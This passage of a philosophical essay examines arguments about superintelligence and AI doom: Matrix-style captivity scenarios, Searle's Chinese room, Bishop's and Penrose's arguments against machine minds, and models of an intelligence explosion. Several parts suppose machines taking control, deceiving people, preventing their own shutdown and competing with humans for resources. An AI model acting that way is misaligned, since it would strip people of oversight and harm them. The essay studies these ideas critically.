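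The source of the captives' food is also unclear. Morpheus says that the machines liquefy the dead and feed them to the living. Starner calculates that an average person of 68 kilograms stores about 390 million joules as fat, enough to feed one captive for 46 days. A population fed only on its own dead would soon die out.

In the script, Morpheus also mentions that the machines combine body heat with "a form of fusion". Brotherton (2009) points out that fusion makes the humans unnecessary, because machines with enough fusion power to grow food for people would have more energy left if they used it directly. Bostrom (2003), in *The Simulation Argument*, calls the idea of keeping brains in tanks to produce power "ridiculous".

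Warwick was making a prediction about the real world, so it has to be consistent with the laws of thermodynamics. The film's plot could still be defended, because everyone in it learned physics inside the Matrix and those laws may be part of the deception.

### Other reasons to keep people alive

Humans would not work as batteries, but machines might have other reasons to keep them. Any lasting captivity would require such a reason, because machines could kill people who were only in the way, as happens in the race ending of *AI 2027*.

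Even a weak reason might be enough for machines to keep humans captive, because feeding people would take relatively little energy. At 97 watts each, eight billion people use about 0.8 terawatts of food energy. The sunlight that reaches the Earth carries about 174,000 terawatts, some 200,000 times as much. Crops waste most of the light that falls on them, so growing the food would take much more than one part in 200,000 of that sunlight, but a civilisation that could build the Matrix could probably supply it.

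A need for human labour might explain Warwick's farms for a time, but it couldn't explain the Matrix, because the workers would have to be awake in the real world. A machine that had just taken power might need people to run mines and power stations until it had built enough robots. But Warwick himself expects robots to outperform people and to build still better robots, so the need wouldn't last.

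The screenwriter John August proposes changing The Matrix so that the machines use people as processors, because human brains can imagine and create in ways that silicon can't. This would be a much better reason to keep people in pods. But people would still outperform a superintelligence at very few mental tasks. It would have to have a strong need for one of those tasks, and get the work from brains already busy with simulated jobs and families.

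Curiosity is a more plausible motive for keeping people in a simulated world. Bostrom (2005), in *Why Make a Matrix?*, suggests that future historians might simulate their own past, or a past in which some great event had turned out differently, that artists might make such worlds as they now make films, and that tourists might visit them. Research would also explain why the inhabitants don't know they are in a simulation, because people who knew they were in an experiment would behave differently. Bostrom acknowledges that very advanced civilisations might have little left to learn from such simulations, or might forbid them on ethical grounds.

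But Bostrom observes that a researcher of this kind could simulate the brains as well, which would be more efficient than keeping bodies floating in pods. The simulated people would be conscious only if substrate independence is true, meaning that consciousness doesn't require a biological brain. If it is false, anyone who wants to study conscious human beings has to keep living brains. The pods therefore make most sense as research equipment if computers can't be conscious, but it would be odd for the machines in the film to believe this, since they are computers themselves.

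Machines might also keep people captive out of something like affection. Warwick mentioned pets, and a contributor to *Philosophers explore The Matrix* (2005) argues that the film's machines farm humans as painlessly as they can, and far more kindly than humans treated livestock. Keeping humans this way would take so few resources that a slight fondness might be enough to save humanity. It would also suit machines that wanted the land, because a person in a pod takes up much less room than one who uses a house and roads. If Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is right, such fondness doesn't come automatically with intelligence, so the machines' makers would have to build it in, or it would have to emerge in training.

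Affection alone doesn't explain the deception. In the film, Agent Smith, a program that polices the Matrix, says that the machines first built a perfect world without suffering, but people refused to accept it and "entire crops were lost". If people really would reject a perfect world, a keeper who was fond of them might give them an ordinary one and not tell them it was simulated. But the only evidence that they would is Smith's line of dialogue, and his calling people "crops" suggests little fondness for them.

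The remaining possibility is that the machine is following a badly worded order. Suppose people build a very powerful machine and instruct it to make them happy. It measures its success by their contentment, which Warwick thought science could already measure. The machine would then have reason to keep people alive, because the dead aren't content, and to take control, because people left to themselves have accidents, start wars and might switch it off. It would also have reason to hide the truth from anyone it would upset. All four claims in the film could follow from this instruction, without hatred or any need for energy. This explanation is a version of the third premise of the shared argument.

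An instruction to make people happy explains the captivity better than it explains the city in which Neo lives. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggested that a machine might carry out the same instruction by putting electrodes in the pleasure centres of people's brains. That would be much simpler than simulating a world, which Warwick's rats did not need. The machine would simulate offices, restaurants and steak only if the people who wrote the instruction had asked for lives that felt normal as well as happy.

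## Whether a computer program can have a mind

Mark Bishop, a professor of cognitive computing at Goldsmiths, University of London, once worked with Warwick at Reading but never shared his fears. In *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI*, Bishop argues that both the singularity and the vision of evil machines subjugating humanity rest on an "ideology", the belief that a program running on a suitable computer will one day reproduce every aspect of the human mind. This belief, which Searle called strong AI, is the boldest version of computationalism.

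Bishop argues that computers lack understanding, consciousness and mathematical insight. He takes his argument about understanding from Searle and the one about mathematical insight from the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose. He developed the one about consciousness himself, from an idea of the philosopher Hilary Putnam. He expects computers to keep improving at particular tasks, such as playing chess, driving cars and predicting the weather. But he compares this progress to a monkey getting nearer to the moon by climbing a tree, and doesn't think it will give computers a mind.

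Premise 1 of the shared argument, that machines can match human intelligence, is about performance. Bishop's arguments therefore weaken the doomsday predictions only if a machine without a mind would have to perform worse than a person.

### The Chinese room

In the late 1970s, Roger Schank's group at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories set in restaurants. Given a story in which a man's hamburger arrives burnt and he storms out without paying, such a program could work out that he hadn't eaten it, though nobody had typed that in. Some researchers claimed that the programs literally understood the stories. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) argued that they didn't, and that no program could understand a story just by running.

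John Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with a stock of Chinese symbols and a rule book in English. People outside pass in slips of paper with more symbols on them, which are questions, though he doesn't know that. He finds the shapes in the rule book, follows its instructions and passes out other symbols, which are sensible answers. The people outside take him for a native speaker. He has done everything a computer does when it runs a program, without understanding the questions or his answers.

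The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* reduces this to two premises and a conclusion:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese that makes any system running it understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. Therefore strong AI is false.

Searle argues that a program deals only with the shapes of symbols. These mean something to the people who write the program or read its output, but nothing in the program connects the symbols with hamburgers or anything else.

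The most common answer is the *systems reply*, which holds that Searle in his room is only one component, like the processor in a computer, and that the understanding belongs to the whole system of man, rule book and paper. Searle responded by imagining that he memorised the rule book and did all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, but he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

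But something could be going on inside Searle's head without his knowing it. Suppose someone asks him in Chinese how tall he is and what he had for breakfast. The answers won't be about his height or his breakfast, because his memories and opinions play no part in producing them. If anyone understands the questions, it is a second mind, whose memories and opinions come from the program. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the virtual mind reply and lists several philosophers who have defended versions of it. On this view, Searle's ignorance of Chinese doesn't show that nobody understands the questions, just as a person can understand English even though no single neuron in their brain does.

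Searle objected that the systems reply begs the question because it merely insists that the system understands. The reply does not prove this, but Searle was the one claiming to have shown that no program could be enough for understanding. Premise 2 supports his conclusion only if any understanding in the room would have to be Searle's own.

The modest size of the room also makes his thought experiment much more persuasive. A language model with 100 billion parameters performs roughly 200 billion multiplications and additions to produce one word or part of a word. A man doing one every second, without sleeping, would need more than 6,000 years per word. This slowness is a reason to put less trust in the feeling that nothing in the room understands, though Searle could fairly answer that it makes no difference to the principle. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland compared Searle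 to a man who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light, and concludes that light can't be an electromagnetic wave. The man is making electromagnetic waves, but he waves the magnet far too slowly for anyone to see them.

Supporters of the *robot reply* concede that a computer shut in a room couldn't know what a hamburger is. But children learn what hamburgers are by seeing and eating them, so perhaps a computer could learn too if it had a body with cameras and arms. Searle answered that this abandons strong AI, because it adds contact with the world to the program. He then imagined himself inside the robot's head. Some of the symbols he receives come from a camera, and some of those he sends out move the robot's legs, but he doesn't know this and still recognizes the symbols only by their shapes. Jerry Fodor, who did much to develop the computational theory of mind, accepted that running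 a program isn't enough for having beliefs. But he pointed out that Searle had tried only one way of connecting symbols to the world, through a man who handles them, and that other ways might work.

If Fodor is right, strong AI as Searle defined it is false, but a robot might still have a mind. Searle argued that a program alone can't produce a mind, but he didn't deny that machines could think. He considered the brain a machine, and he thought people might build another one with the same causal powers, perhaps out of quite different materials. He compared the question of whether this is possible to whether something without chlorophyll could carry out photosynthesis, which only experiment can settle.

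### Pixies in the teacup

Searle had another objection to the systems reply. If the room understands Chinese because it processes information, then his stomach might understand something too, since anyone can describe digestion as information processing. Bishop turned a similar worry into an argument about consciousness, which he calls "Dancing with Pixies".

It begins with a very simple machine, which Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, borrows from the computing pioneer Alan Turing. A wheel clicks round by a third of a turn every second, so it has three positions, q1, q2 and q3. A brake can hold it still. With the brake off, its positions over six seconds are

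q1, q2, q3, q1, q2, q3

Now take a counter, such as the milometer of a car, which over the same six seconds shows

c1, c2, c3, c4, c5, c6

Suppose someone labels c1 and c4 "q1", c2 and c5 "q2", and c3 and c6 "q3". Under this labelling, the counter has gone through the same states as the wheel. Anything that never returns to exactly the same condition could take the counter's place. Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary object qualifies, even a rock, because outside radiation and gravity are always changing it slightly.

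Bishop applies this to a robot:

1. Suppose a robot experiences a red square because its computer is running a certain program.
2. Over a limited time, with a fixed input, the computer goes through one particular sequence of states.
3. If the computation produces the experience, then anything that goes through that sequence has the experience, whatever it consists of.
4. Under a suitable labelling, every rock and teacup goes through that sequence.
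5. Therefore, if the robot has the experience, so does every rock and teacup.

Other labellings would give the teacup every other experience that a program could produce, and Bishop pictures these as little pixies dancing in everything. He thinks this is absurd and concludes that a program cannot make a robot conscious. Some philosophers believe that consciousness is everywhere, but it is much harder to believe that a teacup has all possible experiences at once.

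In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, the philosopher David Chalmers (1996) had already attacked premise 4 of Putnam's version. He argued that going through the right states once isn't the same as running a program, because a program also determines what would have happened if the input had been different. If someone had braked the wheel at q3, it would have stayed there while the counter went on to c4, and the labels would no longer have matched. For Chalmers, an object runs a program only if the right *counterfactuals*, or statements about what would have happened, are true of it. A videotape of his life might go through the same states as he does, but it can't respond to anything new, so it doesn't think.

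Chalmers conceded much of Putnam's argument. He showed that any object containing a clock and a dial runs every program that takes no input, and inferred that such programs are too simple to describe a mind. Some programs with input are also too easy to run, since an object with the right outward behaviour needs only a dial and a record of everything that has happened to it. He therefore proposed describing minds with programs whose states have many separate parts, each changing in a way that depends on the others. To run such a program, an object needs a separate physical region for each part, and the regions must affect one another in all the ways the program specifies. A rock has nothing similar to the billions of neurons that interact this way in a brain.

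Bishop answered with a thought experiment about a robot that looks steadily at a red square and keeps reporting its colour. Because the input never changes, the robot's computer never uses most of its program. An engineer deletes the unused branches one by one until only a single series of steps remains. By then the robot would report a red square whatever was in front of it, so the counterfactuals are gone. But each deletion removed only something the computer wasn't using, and it would be strange if that could make the robot's experience fade. Bishop concludes that counterfactuals can't make the difference between a conscious robot and an unconscious one.

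This is a serious difficulty for Chalmers. He had mentioned a similar one in a note to his paper, crediting it to the philosopher Tim Maudlin, but put off discussing it. But Bishop's deletions don't make the robot equivalent to the rock, because the trimmed robot still has circuits in which each state causes the next. The rock matches the robot only because someone with a list of the robot's states has attached labels to it. Bishop treats the trimmed robot as a copy of one that runs on a counter and a set of labels. A computationalist can reject that step by holding that experience depends on what the parts of a system actually do to one another, and not on unused branches or labels. This brings her somewhat closer to Searle, who always held that a mind depends on the causal powers of the thing that has it.

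The philosopher Oron Shagrir argues that even on Chalmers's stricter account, one object can run several such programs at the same time, so computationalism might imply that one body can have several minds. Bishop's argument is therefore still in dispute. However, it concerns only consciousness, and the robot in it reports the red square equally well whether or not it has any experience.

### Gödel's theorem

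In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that no consistent system of axioms and mechanical rules that covers basic arithmetic can prove every truth of arithmetic. He showed how to write, for any such system, an arithmetical sentence that amounts to "this system cannot prove this sentence". If the system proved it, the system would be inconsistent. So a consistent system can't prove the sentence, which is therefore true.

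The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that Gödel's theorem sets minds apart from machines, and Penrose developed the argument in two books. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* explains it, a machine that states arithmetical truths corresponds to a formal system whose theorems are the machine's output. That system has a Gödel sentence, which the machine can never state as a truth but a human can see is true. The human can therefore do something the machine can't, and the same goes for any other machine proposed as a model of the mind. Lucas offered a way to refute each proposed machine as it came along, rather than a single proof that minds are better.

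The weak step is the claim that a human can see that the sentence is true. Gödel's reasoning shows that the sentence is true *if* the system is consistent, and a machine can prove that conditional statement too. To conclude that the sentence is true, the human must also know that the system is consistent. It may be reasonable to claim this knowledge for a short list of axioms about whole numbers, but not for a program as complicated as a mathematician's brain, which nobody could survey. Gödel also proved that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. If a mathematician's reasoning did follow a program, she would be unable to prove it consistent by that same reasoning. Mathematicians do seem to be in this position, since none of them has proved that her own beliefs will never lead to a contradiction.

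In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2013) asks why the machine in the argument must never make a mistake, when no human mathematician has met that standard. He also offers the sentence "Penrose will never affirm this statement". Penrose can't affirm it without contradicting himself, but anyone else can see that it is true and say so, and so could a computer program. Being unable to assert such a sentence about oneself therefore doesn't show a lack of insight.

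Penrose later produced a second argument, which Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, considers much more interesting than the first. In this argument, a mathematician supposes that she is a certain formal system. Because she trusts her own reasoning, she concludes that the system, with this supposition added, proves only truths. She can then see that the Gödel sentence of the enlarged system is true. But the enlarged system can't prove that sentence, though it was meant to include everything she could work out. The supposition must therefore be false, and since it could have been about any formal system, she is not a formal system at all.

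In *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose's new argument*, Shapiro objects that Penrose's reasoning seems to need a concept of truth that applies to every sentence, including sentences about truth. Such a concept leads to the paradox of "this sentence is false", so if Penrose uses it, his premises contradict one another before he has shown anything about machines. The usual ways of restricting the concept either make his reasoning fail or require further assumptions.

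Penrose also needed something in the brain that could do what no computer can. With the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff, he proposed that tiny structures called microtubules respond to undiscovered effects of quantum gravity. Aaronson replies that, according to later calculations, a warm, wet brain would destroy the necessary quantum states far too quickly. He adds that microtubules aren't unique to neurons.

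Even if Penrose were right about the brain, people might still build an artificial one. He regards the brain as a physical mechanism that depends on certain quantum processes, and Chalmers points out in *The Singularity* (2010) that engineers could try to build machines that use the same processes. The idea of an intelligence explosion does not require the machines to be ordinary computers.

### From "no mind" to "no superintelligence"

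Bishop concludes from his three arguments that a "humanity gap" will always remain between people and computers. He thinks that however good AI becomes, a human mind working with it will be more powerful than the AI alone, and that the singularity will therefore never come.

This doesn't follow from the first two arguments. The program in the Chinese room answers questions as well as a native speaker does. Searle only assumed that such a program was possible, but his argument gives no reason to doubt it. The robot in Bishop's own argument performs just as well without being conscious. Only the argument from Gödel's theorem implies that computers must fail at some task, and it is the weakest of the three. The task is to state one peculiar sentence about oneself, and failing at it would be unlikely to stop a machine from designing computers or winning a war.

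People may well have something that computers lack and still not get better results. A weather forecaster is conscious and understands what it is to get wet, but Bishop doesn't suggest that this will keep her forecasts better than a computer's. On one reading, his claim about partnership is almost trivial, since a person who knows when to leave a machine alone can't make its results worse. To rule out the singularity, the person has to improve those results. A beginner at chess who sometimes overruled a strong program would usually make its play worse.

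Bishop says computers lack mathematical insight, among other things, so mathematics is a good place to test the claim. When the research institute Epoch AI introduced the hardest tier of its FrontierMath benchmark in July 2025, the best system solved about 5 per cent of the 50 problems. Later systems have scored several times higher.

Some AI systems also write proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Even when a proof passes the check, people still have to make sure that the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant and decide whether the theorem was worth proving.

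This undermines Bishop's reason for his claim about partnership. Either these systems have mathematical insight, and he was wrong about what computers lack, or at least some difficult mathematics doesn't require insight. It doesn't refute the claim itself, because none of this compares a machine alone with a machine and a mathematician together.

His comparison is also the wrong one for the shared argument. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine by comparing it with people, not with people helped by such a machine. Even if a person and a superintelligence together would always outperform the superintelligence alone, the superintelligence could still outperform every unaided human being. People would also benefit from the partnership only as long as the superintelligence cooperated, which it does not do in the doomsday predictions.

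Bishop considers armed robots that act without human supervision a real threat to humanity, even if they have no minds. He also argues that machines without minds would have no goals of their own, but that is an objection to premise 3.

### What test results can show about understanding

A high score on unfamiliar problems is good evidence of an ability to solve problems of that kind. If understanding is an ability, such as being able to apply an idea to new cases, explain it and notice mistakes, then tests can provide evidence for or against it. Bishop cites an experiment in which an image-recognition network misclassified pictures that researchers had changed too slightly for a person to notice. A system that had grasped what cats look like shouldn't be so easy to fool, and the network's score on ordinary pictures did not reveal this weakness.

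If "understanding" means what Searle meant by it, no test result could show whether a program understands, because he designed the Chinese room so that its answers would be perfect. Even a system that solved every problem in mathematics would not refute his 1980 argument. For the same reason, the argument does not help predict what the next model will be able to do.

Aaronson makes a similar point about Penrose's claim that mathematicians can simply see that arithmetic is consistent. He likens it to the claim that a robot could never enjoy strawberries but could only say that it did. He asks how anyone knows that the robot doesn't enjoy them, or that other people do. Searle's answer to the question about other people was that his subject was what it means to have a mind, not how to tell who has one. That distinction is fair, and it means that a machine's builders cannot tell from its behaviour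 alone whether it has a mind.

### Uploading a mind and matching one

For some predictions about the singularity, it matters a great deal whether a computer program can be conscious. *Mind uploading* means copying the organisation of a person's brain into a computer, in the hope that the person will go on living as a program. Kurzweil was hoping for something like this when Searle told him in the hotel bar that robots couldn't be conscious.

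Searle's argument applies to uploading. When critics suggested simulating every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain, he imagined a man opening and closing valves in a system of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. The system produces correct answers in Chinese, but in Searle's view neither the man nor the pipes understand them. If he is right, an upload could talk like the dead person and describe her childhood without having a mind.

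The best case for uploading is a thought experiment in which the change is gradual. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a patient, Otto, whose neurons fail one at a time. Surgeons replace each one with a device that sends the same signals to its neighbours, and Otto goes on talking and behaving as before. Anyone who thinks his mind disappears during this process has to explain at which neuron it goes and why he doesn't complain. Chalmers holds that a system with the same internal computational structure as a person, and not just the same outward behaviour, would also have the same consciousness and understanding. He treats whether it would be the same person or only a copy as a separate question.

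There may also be a physical obstacle to copying. Aaronson explores the possibility that a brain's behaviour depends on quantum states that nobody could measure without disturbing them, which would prevent any scanner from making an exact copy of a particular person. He is sceptical of the idea, and adds that even if it were true, someone might build a "mockup" that could fool the person's closest friends and relatives, possibly for decades. But if the person had paid for the mockup in order to survive, it would not give her what she wanted.

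Uploading therefore depends on computationalism, or at least substrate independence, as do Matrix-style predictions in which people have no living brains outside the simulation.

Premise 1 of the shared argument requires only that a machine can do what people do. Chalmers makes this explicit by measuring intelligence entirely by behaviour, and he observes that machines with superintelligent output would transform the world whether or not they were conscious. Suppose a brilliant computer scientist has herself uploaded and the copy works perfectly, but Searle is right that running a program is not enough to produce a mind. The scientist is dead and no mind has replaced hers, but the program can still design computers as well as she could, and its owners can run as many copies of it as they have machines for.

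## Whether machine intelligence can grow explosively

If a program can design computers as well as a brilliant scientist can, it can also work on its own successor. Premise 2 of the shared argument is that machines will improve very fast once they match people. The usual reason for believing it is Good's intelligence explosion, in which each machine designs a better one.

### From Good to Chalmers

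Good's ultraintelligent machine is by definition better than any person at designing machines. As Chalmers spells out, it can therefore design a better machine than any that people can design. If people designed it, it is one of the machines that people can design, so it can design something better than itself. The same goes for the new machine and for each one after it.

Good compares the machine with individuals, but large teams build AI systems. A machine that beat each engineer separately might still be a worse designer than all of them together. Its owners could address this by running many copies, and the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff wrote about a rapidly growing population of artificial researchers in 1985. A harder problem is that each machine might improve on the last by a smaller margin, in which case intelligence could keep increasing forever without increasing much overall.

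Chalmers's version, from 2010, has three levels. AI is at least as intelligent as an average person. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. He argues:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
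4. Therefore there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so even a fairly leisurely singularity would make the argument's conclusion true.

Chalmers gives two arguments for step 1. First, the brain appears to be a machine, made of parts that obey physical laws, so a detailed enough simulation of it should behave as a person does. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. He acknowledges that evolution may have needed enormous luck.

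For step 2, he assumes that people will make the first AI by an *extendible* method, one that they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Sexual reproduction produces human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children. Copying a brain into a computer may not be extendible either, because past a certain point a more accurate copy is no more intelligent. He thinks machine learning probably is extendible, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm and extend the training.

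The computer scientist Toby Walsh disputes this in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016). He points out that better learning algorithms had been slow and difficult to find, and that such algorithms often stop improving on a task however much researchers tweak them. Progress over the next ten years counted against his argument, largely because developers kept enlarging data sets and networks, to which he had himself attributed the recent successes of deep learning.

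Step 3 depends on what Chalmers calls the *proportionality thesis*, the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose the first AI+ is 10 per cent more intelligent than its designers. If the thesis is true, it can design a system at least 10 per cent more intelligent than itself. After 49 such generations, intelligence has grown more than a hundredfold. The thesis has to hold for only one kind of machine that people can build, and only for the generations it takes to reach superintelligence.

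Chalmers qualifies every step with the words "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, an energy shortage, a ban or a lack of interest. A natural limit on intelligence doesn't count. If it did, the conclusion would be close to trivial, since it would mean only that superintelligence will arise unless something prevents it.

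Chalmers thinks that motives are the most likely obstacle to an intelligence explosion. People may choose not to build AI+, or AI+ systems may decline to build successors because they realise it isn't in their interests. A machine that cared about its own goals would have the same reason to fear a more intelligent successor as people have to fear the machine. When Chalmers discussed this with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, the cadets and staff agreed that the US government wouldn't prevent the research, because a foreign power would then be more likely to build AI+ first.

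### Three growth curves

Whether the gains shrink, hold steady or increase makes an enormous difference, as a simple equation shows:

dI/dt = k × Iᵃ

I is the intelligence of the best machines, which in this model also do the research, and dI/dt is how fast that intelligence rises. The constant k sets the pace at the start. The exponent a measures how strongly higher intelligence speeds up further improvement. If a = 1, machines twice as intelligent make progress twice as fast, which is roughly the proportionality thesis. If a is less than 1, they make progress less than twice as fast, perhaps because the remaining problems are harder.

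With I = 1 at the start and k = 0.1 a year, the solutions for three values of a are:

| Years | a = 0.5: I = (1 + 0.05t)² | a = 1: I = e^(0.1t) | a = 2: I = 1/(1 − 0.1t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 9 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 2.72 | Infinite |
| 30 | 6.25 | 20.1 | No value |

All three curves initially rise by 10 per cent a year and are still close together after five years, so someone who measured progress during those years could easily mistake one for another.

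Only an exponent a greater than 1 gives a singularity in the mathematical sense, where the curve reaches infinity at a definite time. Walsh complains that many people who predict a singularity argue only for exponential growth, in which intelligence is finite at every date. No real machine would become infinitely intelligent, so when a is greater than 1, the model must break down before the predicted date, most likely because energy or materials run short.

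Whether the curve reaches infinity in a finite time is a poor guide to danger, because exponential growth can also make machines hard to control. If a = 1.1 and k is 0.1 a year, the curve reaches infinity after 100 years, but I is just 2.87 after ten. If a = 1 and k is 1 a year, growth is exponential and there is never a singularity, yet I is about 22,000 after ten years.

Bostrom's model of the explosion fits the same equation. In his model, a system's rate of improvement equals the quality-weighted effort put into improving it, divided by its *recalcitrance*, which is how much effort each further improvement takes. If effort grows in proportion to I and recalcitrance is constant, then a = 1. To get a faster curve, Bostrom supposes that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, in proportion to 1/I. The rate of growth is then proportional to I divided by 1/I, or I², so a = 2.

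Walsh also asks why runaway growth should begin at the human level. Human intelligence is one stretch of a spectrum that also includes cockroaches and mice, and since Copernicus and Darwin scientists have repeatedly found that people are less special than they thought. But the human level matters in practice, because machine intelligence has no effect on the pace of research while people do all of it. The feedback in the equation starts only when machines do a large share of the work. Chalmers adds that a machine could start the process while still well below people in most respects, if it were good enough at improving AI systems.

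### Harder ideas and slower parts

The philosopher David Thorstad has made the most thorough case against the growth assumptions. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), he is willing to grant that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level, but he denies that they will then improve at an accelerating rate until they are several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. At 2 per cent growth a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, and even if it doubled every two years, it would take 20 years. He reports that the same increase takes less than 18 months in Bostrom's model.

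Thorstad thinks explosive growth in machine intelligence is an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence, because rapid growth often levels off. In 1960, researchers published a model in which continued growth would make the world's population infinite by 2026. The population has instead reached a little over 8 billion, and the United Nations projection Thorstad cites has it flattening at about 11 billion by 2100.

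Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish are caught first. In the 1950s, every billion inflation-adjusted dollars spent on pharmaceutical research led to more than forty drugs approved by American regulators. By the 2000s it led to less than one. The number fell because researchers had already found the easy drugs, not because they had become lazy or stupid. He argues that machines would run into the same difficulty, since it lies in the problems and not in whoever is working on them.

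Computer chips are his most relevant example. For decades the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, but between 1971 and 2014 the research effort behind each doubling grew 18-fold. This also undermines Bostrom's reason for expecting recalcitrance to fall, which was that roughly constant effort had been producing steady exponential improvement in hardware and software.

The same figures can also be used to argue for an explosion. Doubling every two years for 43 years multiplies the number of transistors by about 3 million. Suppose the researchers had been programs running on those chips, and their output had risen in proportion to the number of transistors. Research effort would then have grown 3-million-fold, when 18-fold growth was enough to maintain the pace of doubling. In the equation, a would have been about 1.8. An explosion is therefore possible even if ideas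 become much harder to find, provided that better machines do enough extra research. Some defenders of the singularity build declining research productivity into their models, as Thorstad acknowledges.

So it matters how much more research a machine can do when its hardware improves. Thorstad cites a 2022 survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, computing power had grown exponentially while performance had improved only linearly. Altman, quoted in Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, similarly says that a language model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources that go into it. If research ability behaved like that, each equal improvement would take several times the resources of the one before, and growth would eventually become slower than exponential.

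But the result for chess and Go depends on the scale. Strength in these games is usually given as an Elo rating, which is logarithmic. A player who is 400 points ahead should score about ten times as many points as the opponent, and one who is 800 points ahead about a hundred times as many. A steady rise in Elo rating is thus an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Altman also claims, after his remark about logarithms, that the economic value of a steady rise in intelligence grows faster than exponentially. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but the two claims are consistent.

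Bottlenecks are a stronger objection. If the steps that take up nine-tenths of a process's time become almost instantaneous and the rest stay as slow as they were, the whole process becomes only about ten times as fast. Thorstad applies this to algorithms and then to the industry that would have to build the machines, including mines, power stations and chip factories. A superintelligence might design a better factory in an afternoon, but it would still have to wait for the factory to be built. Better software might not need a new factory, so an explosion in software could continue for a time on existing chips. How far it would go depends on how much the algorithms can still be improved, which nobody knows.

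Physics also sets limits. According to Thorstad, the smallest transistors were only about ten times the diameter of a typical atom, and chips overheat if engineers push too much energy through them. Chalmers accepts that physical laws limit intelligence, but he sees little reason to think human brains come close to the limit. He says it would be surprising if evolution had stopped so close to it.

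Chalmers offers much less support for the proportionality thesis itself. He observes that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was fairly small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad answers that this is one case from the very beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful. He adds that it concerns design talent rather than general intelligence, since some of Turing's contemporaries may well have been more intelligent but unable to design a computer.

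Chalmers had already considered a case in which a 10 per cent gain leads to a 5 per cent gain, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Even if this continued forever, the total gain would be only 21 per cent. Walsh thinks most AI systems have behaved rather like this, with quick early progress followed by great difficulty. Chalmers replies that a limited gain in intelligence combined with a large gain in speed would still have some of the effects of an explosion.

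### Thinking faster and thinking better

Speed alone could produce a singularity on paper. In 1996 Yudkowsky imagined artificial researchers working on faster computers, whose speed doubles with every two years of work. The first doubling after they reach the human level takes two years. They then think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, and the one after that six months. The times add up to four years:

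2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4

By then the number of doublings would be infinite. Chalmers calls this a speed explosion and treats it as logically separate from an intelligence explosion, though either could contribute to the other.

Walsh objects that speed doesn't make anything more intelligent. He adapts an idea of Vinge's, saying that a dog would be unlikely to play chess even if it could think faster. This is a good reason not to expect human-level machines merely because computers are getting faster. It is a weaker reply to Yudkowsky, who starts with machines that already think as well as people do. More thinking time can improve the performance of someone who already plays chess, and a player with an hour for each move usually beats an equal who has a minute.

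In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the AI theorist Marcus Hutter (2012) asks what a speed explosion would look like to those inside it. Suppose people live as programs in a simulated world, and engineers double the speed of the whole simulation. The inhabitants would notice no change unless they could see the outside world, which would seem to slow down. To people outside, the inhabitants would seem to speed up until no one could follow what they were doing. Hutter suspects that outsiders would eventually see only something like random noise, so perhaps neither group would experience an intelligence explosion.

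A doomsday prediction concerns only outsiders, and the danger to them depends partly on whether the explosion is inward or outward. Hutter calls it inward if the machines keep turning the same matter into better computers, and outward if they turn more and more matter into computers. An inward explosion might be just an interesting sight. In an outward one, people would have to compete with the machines for resources and could probably only flee.

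Speed would give machines an advantage in such a contest even if they were no wiser than their opponents. A machine that thought a thousand times as fast as a person would do almost three years of thinking in a day. It would still have to wait for experiments to finish and for people to respond, so its advantage would be greatest in work done entirely on computers.

Hutter also considers whether intelligence has a ceiling. In noughts and crosses it does, because any careful player can learn a perfect strategy that no superintelligence could improve on. Chess has a perfect strategy too, though nobody could compute it in practice. For the real world, Hutter uses a measure he developed with Shane Legg. They define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments and score it between zero and one. AIXI, an ideal agent that no computer could run, has the highest score.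 Hutter doubts that people are close to the top of this scale, but he can't rule it out.

Some problems also stay hard for any computer. If the only way to solve a puzzle is to try every combination of n switches, there are 2ⁿ combinations, and a computer a million times as fast can handle only about 20 more switches in the same time. Walsh argues that even exponential progress can't remove this limit. He admits that AI systems usually look for good solutions instead of perfect ones, although for some problems even good solutions are too hard to find. People face the same limits, so hard problems would restrain a superintelligence without giving its human opponents any advantage.

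### Whether intelligence is one quantity

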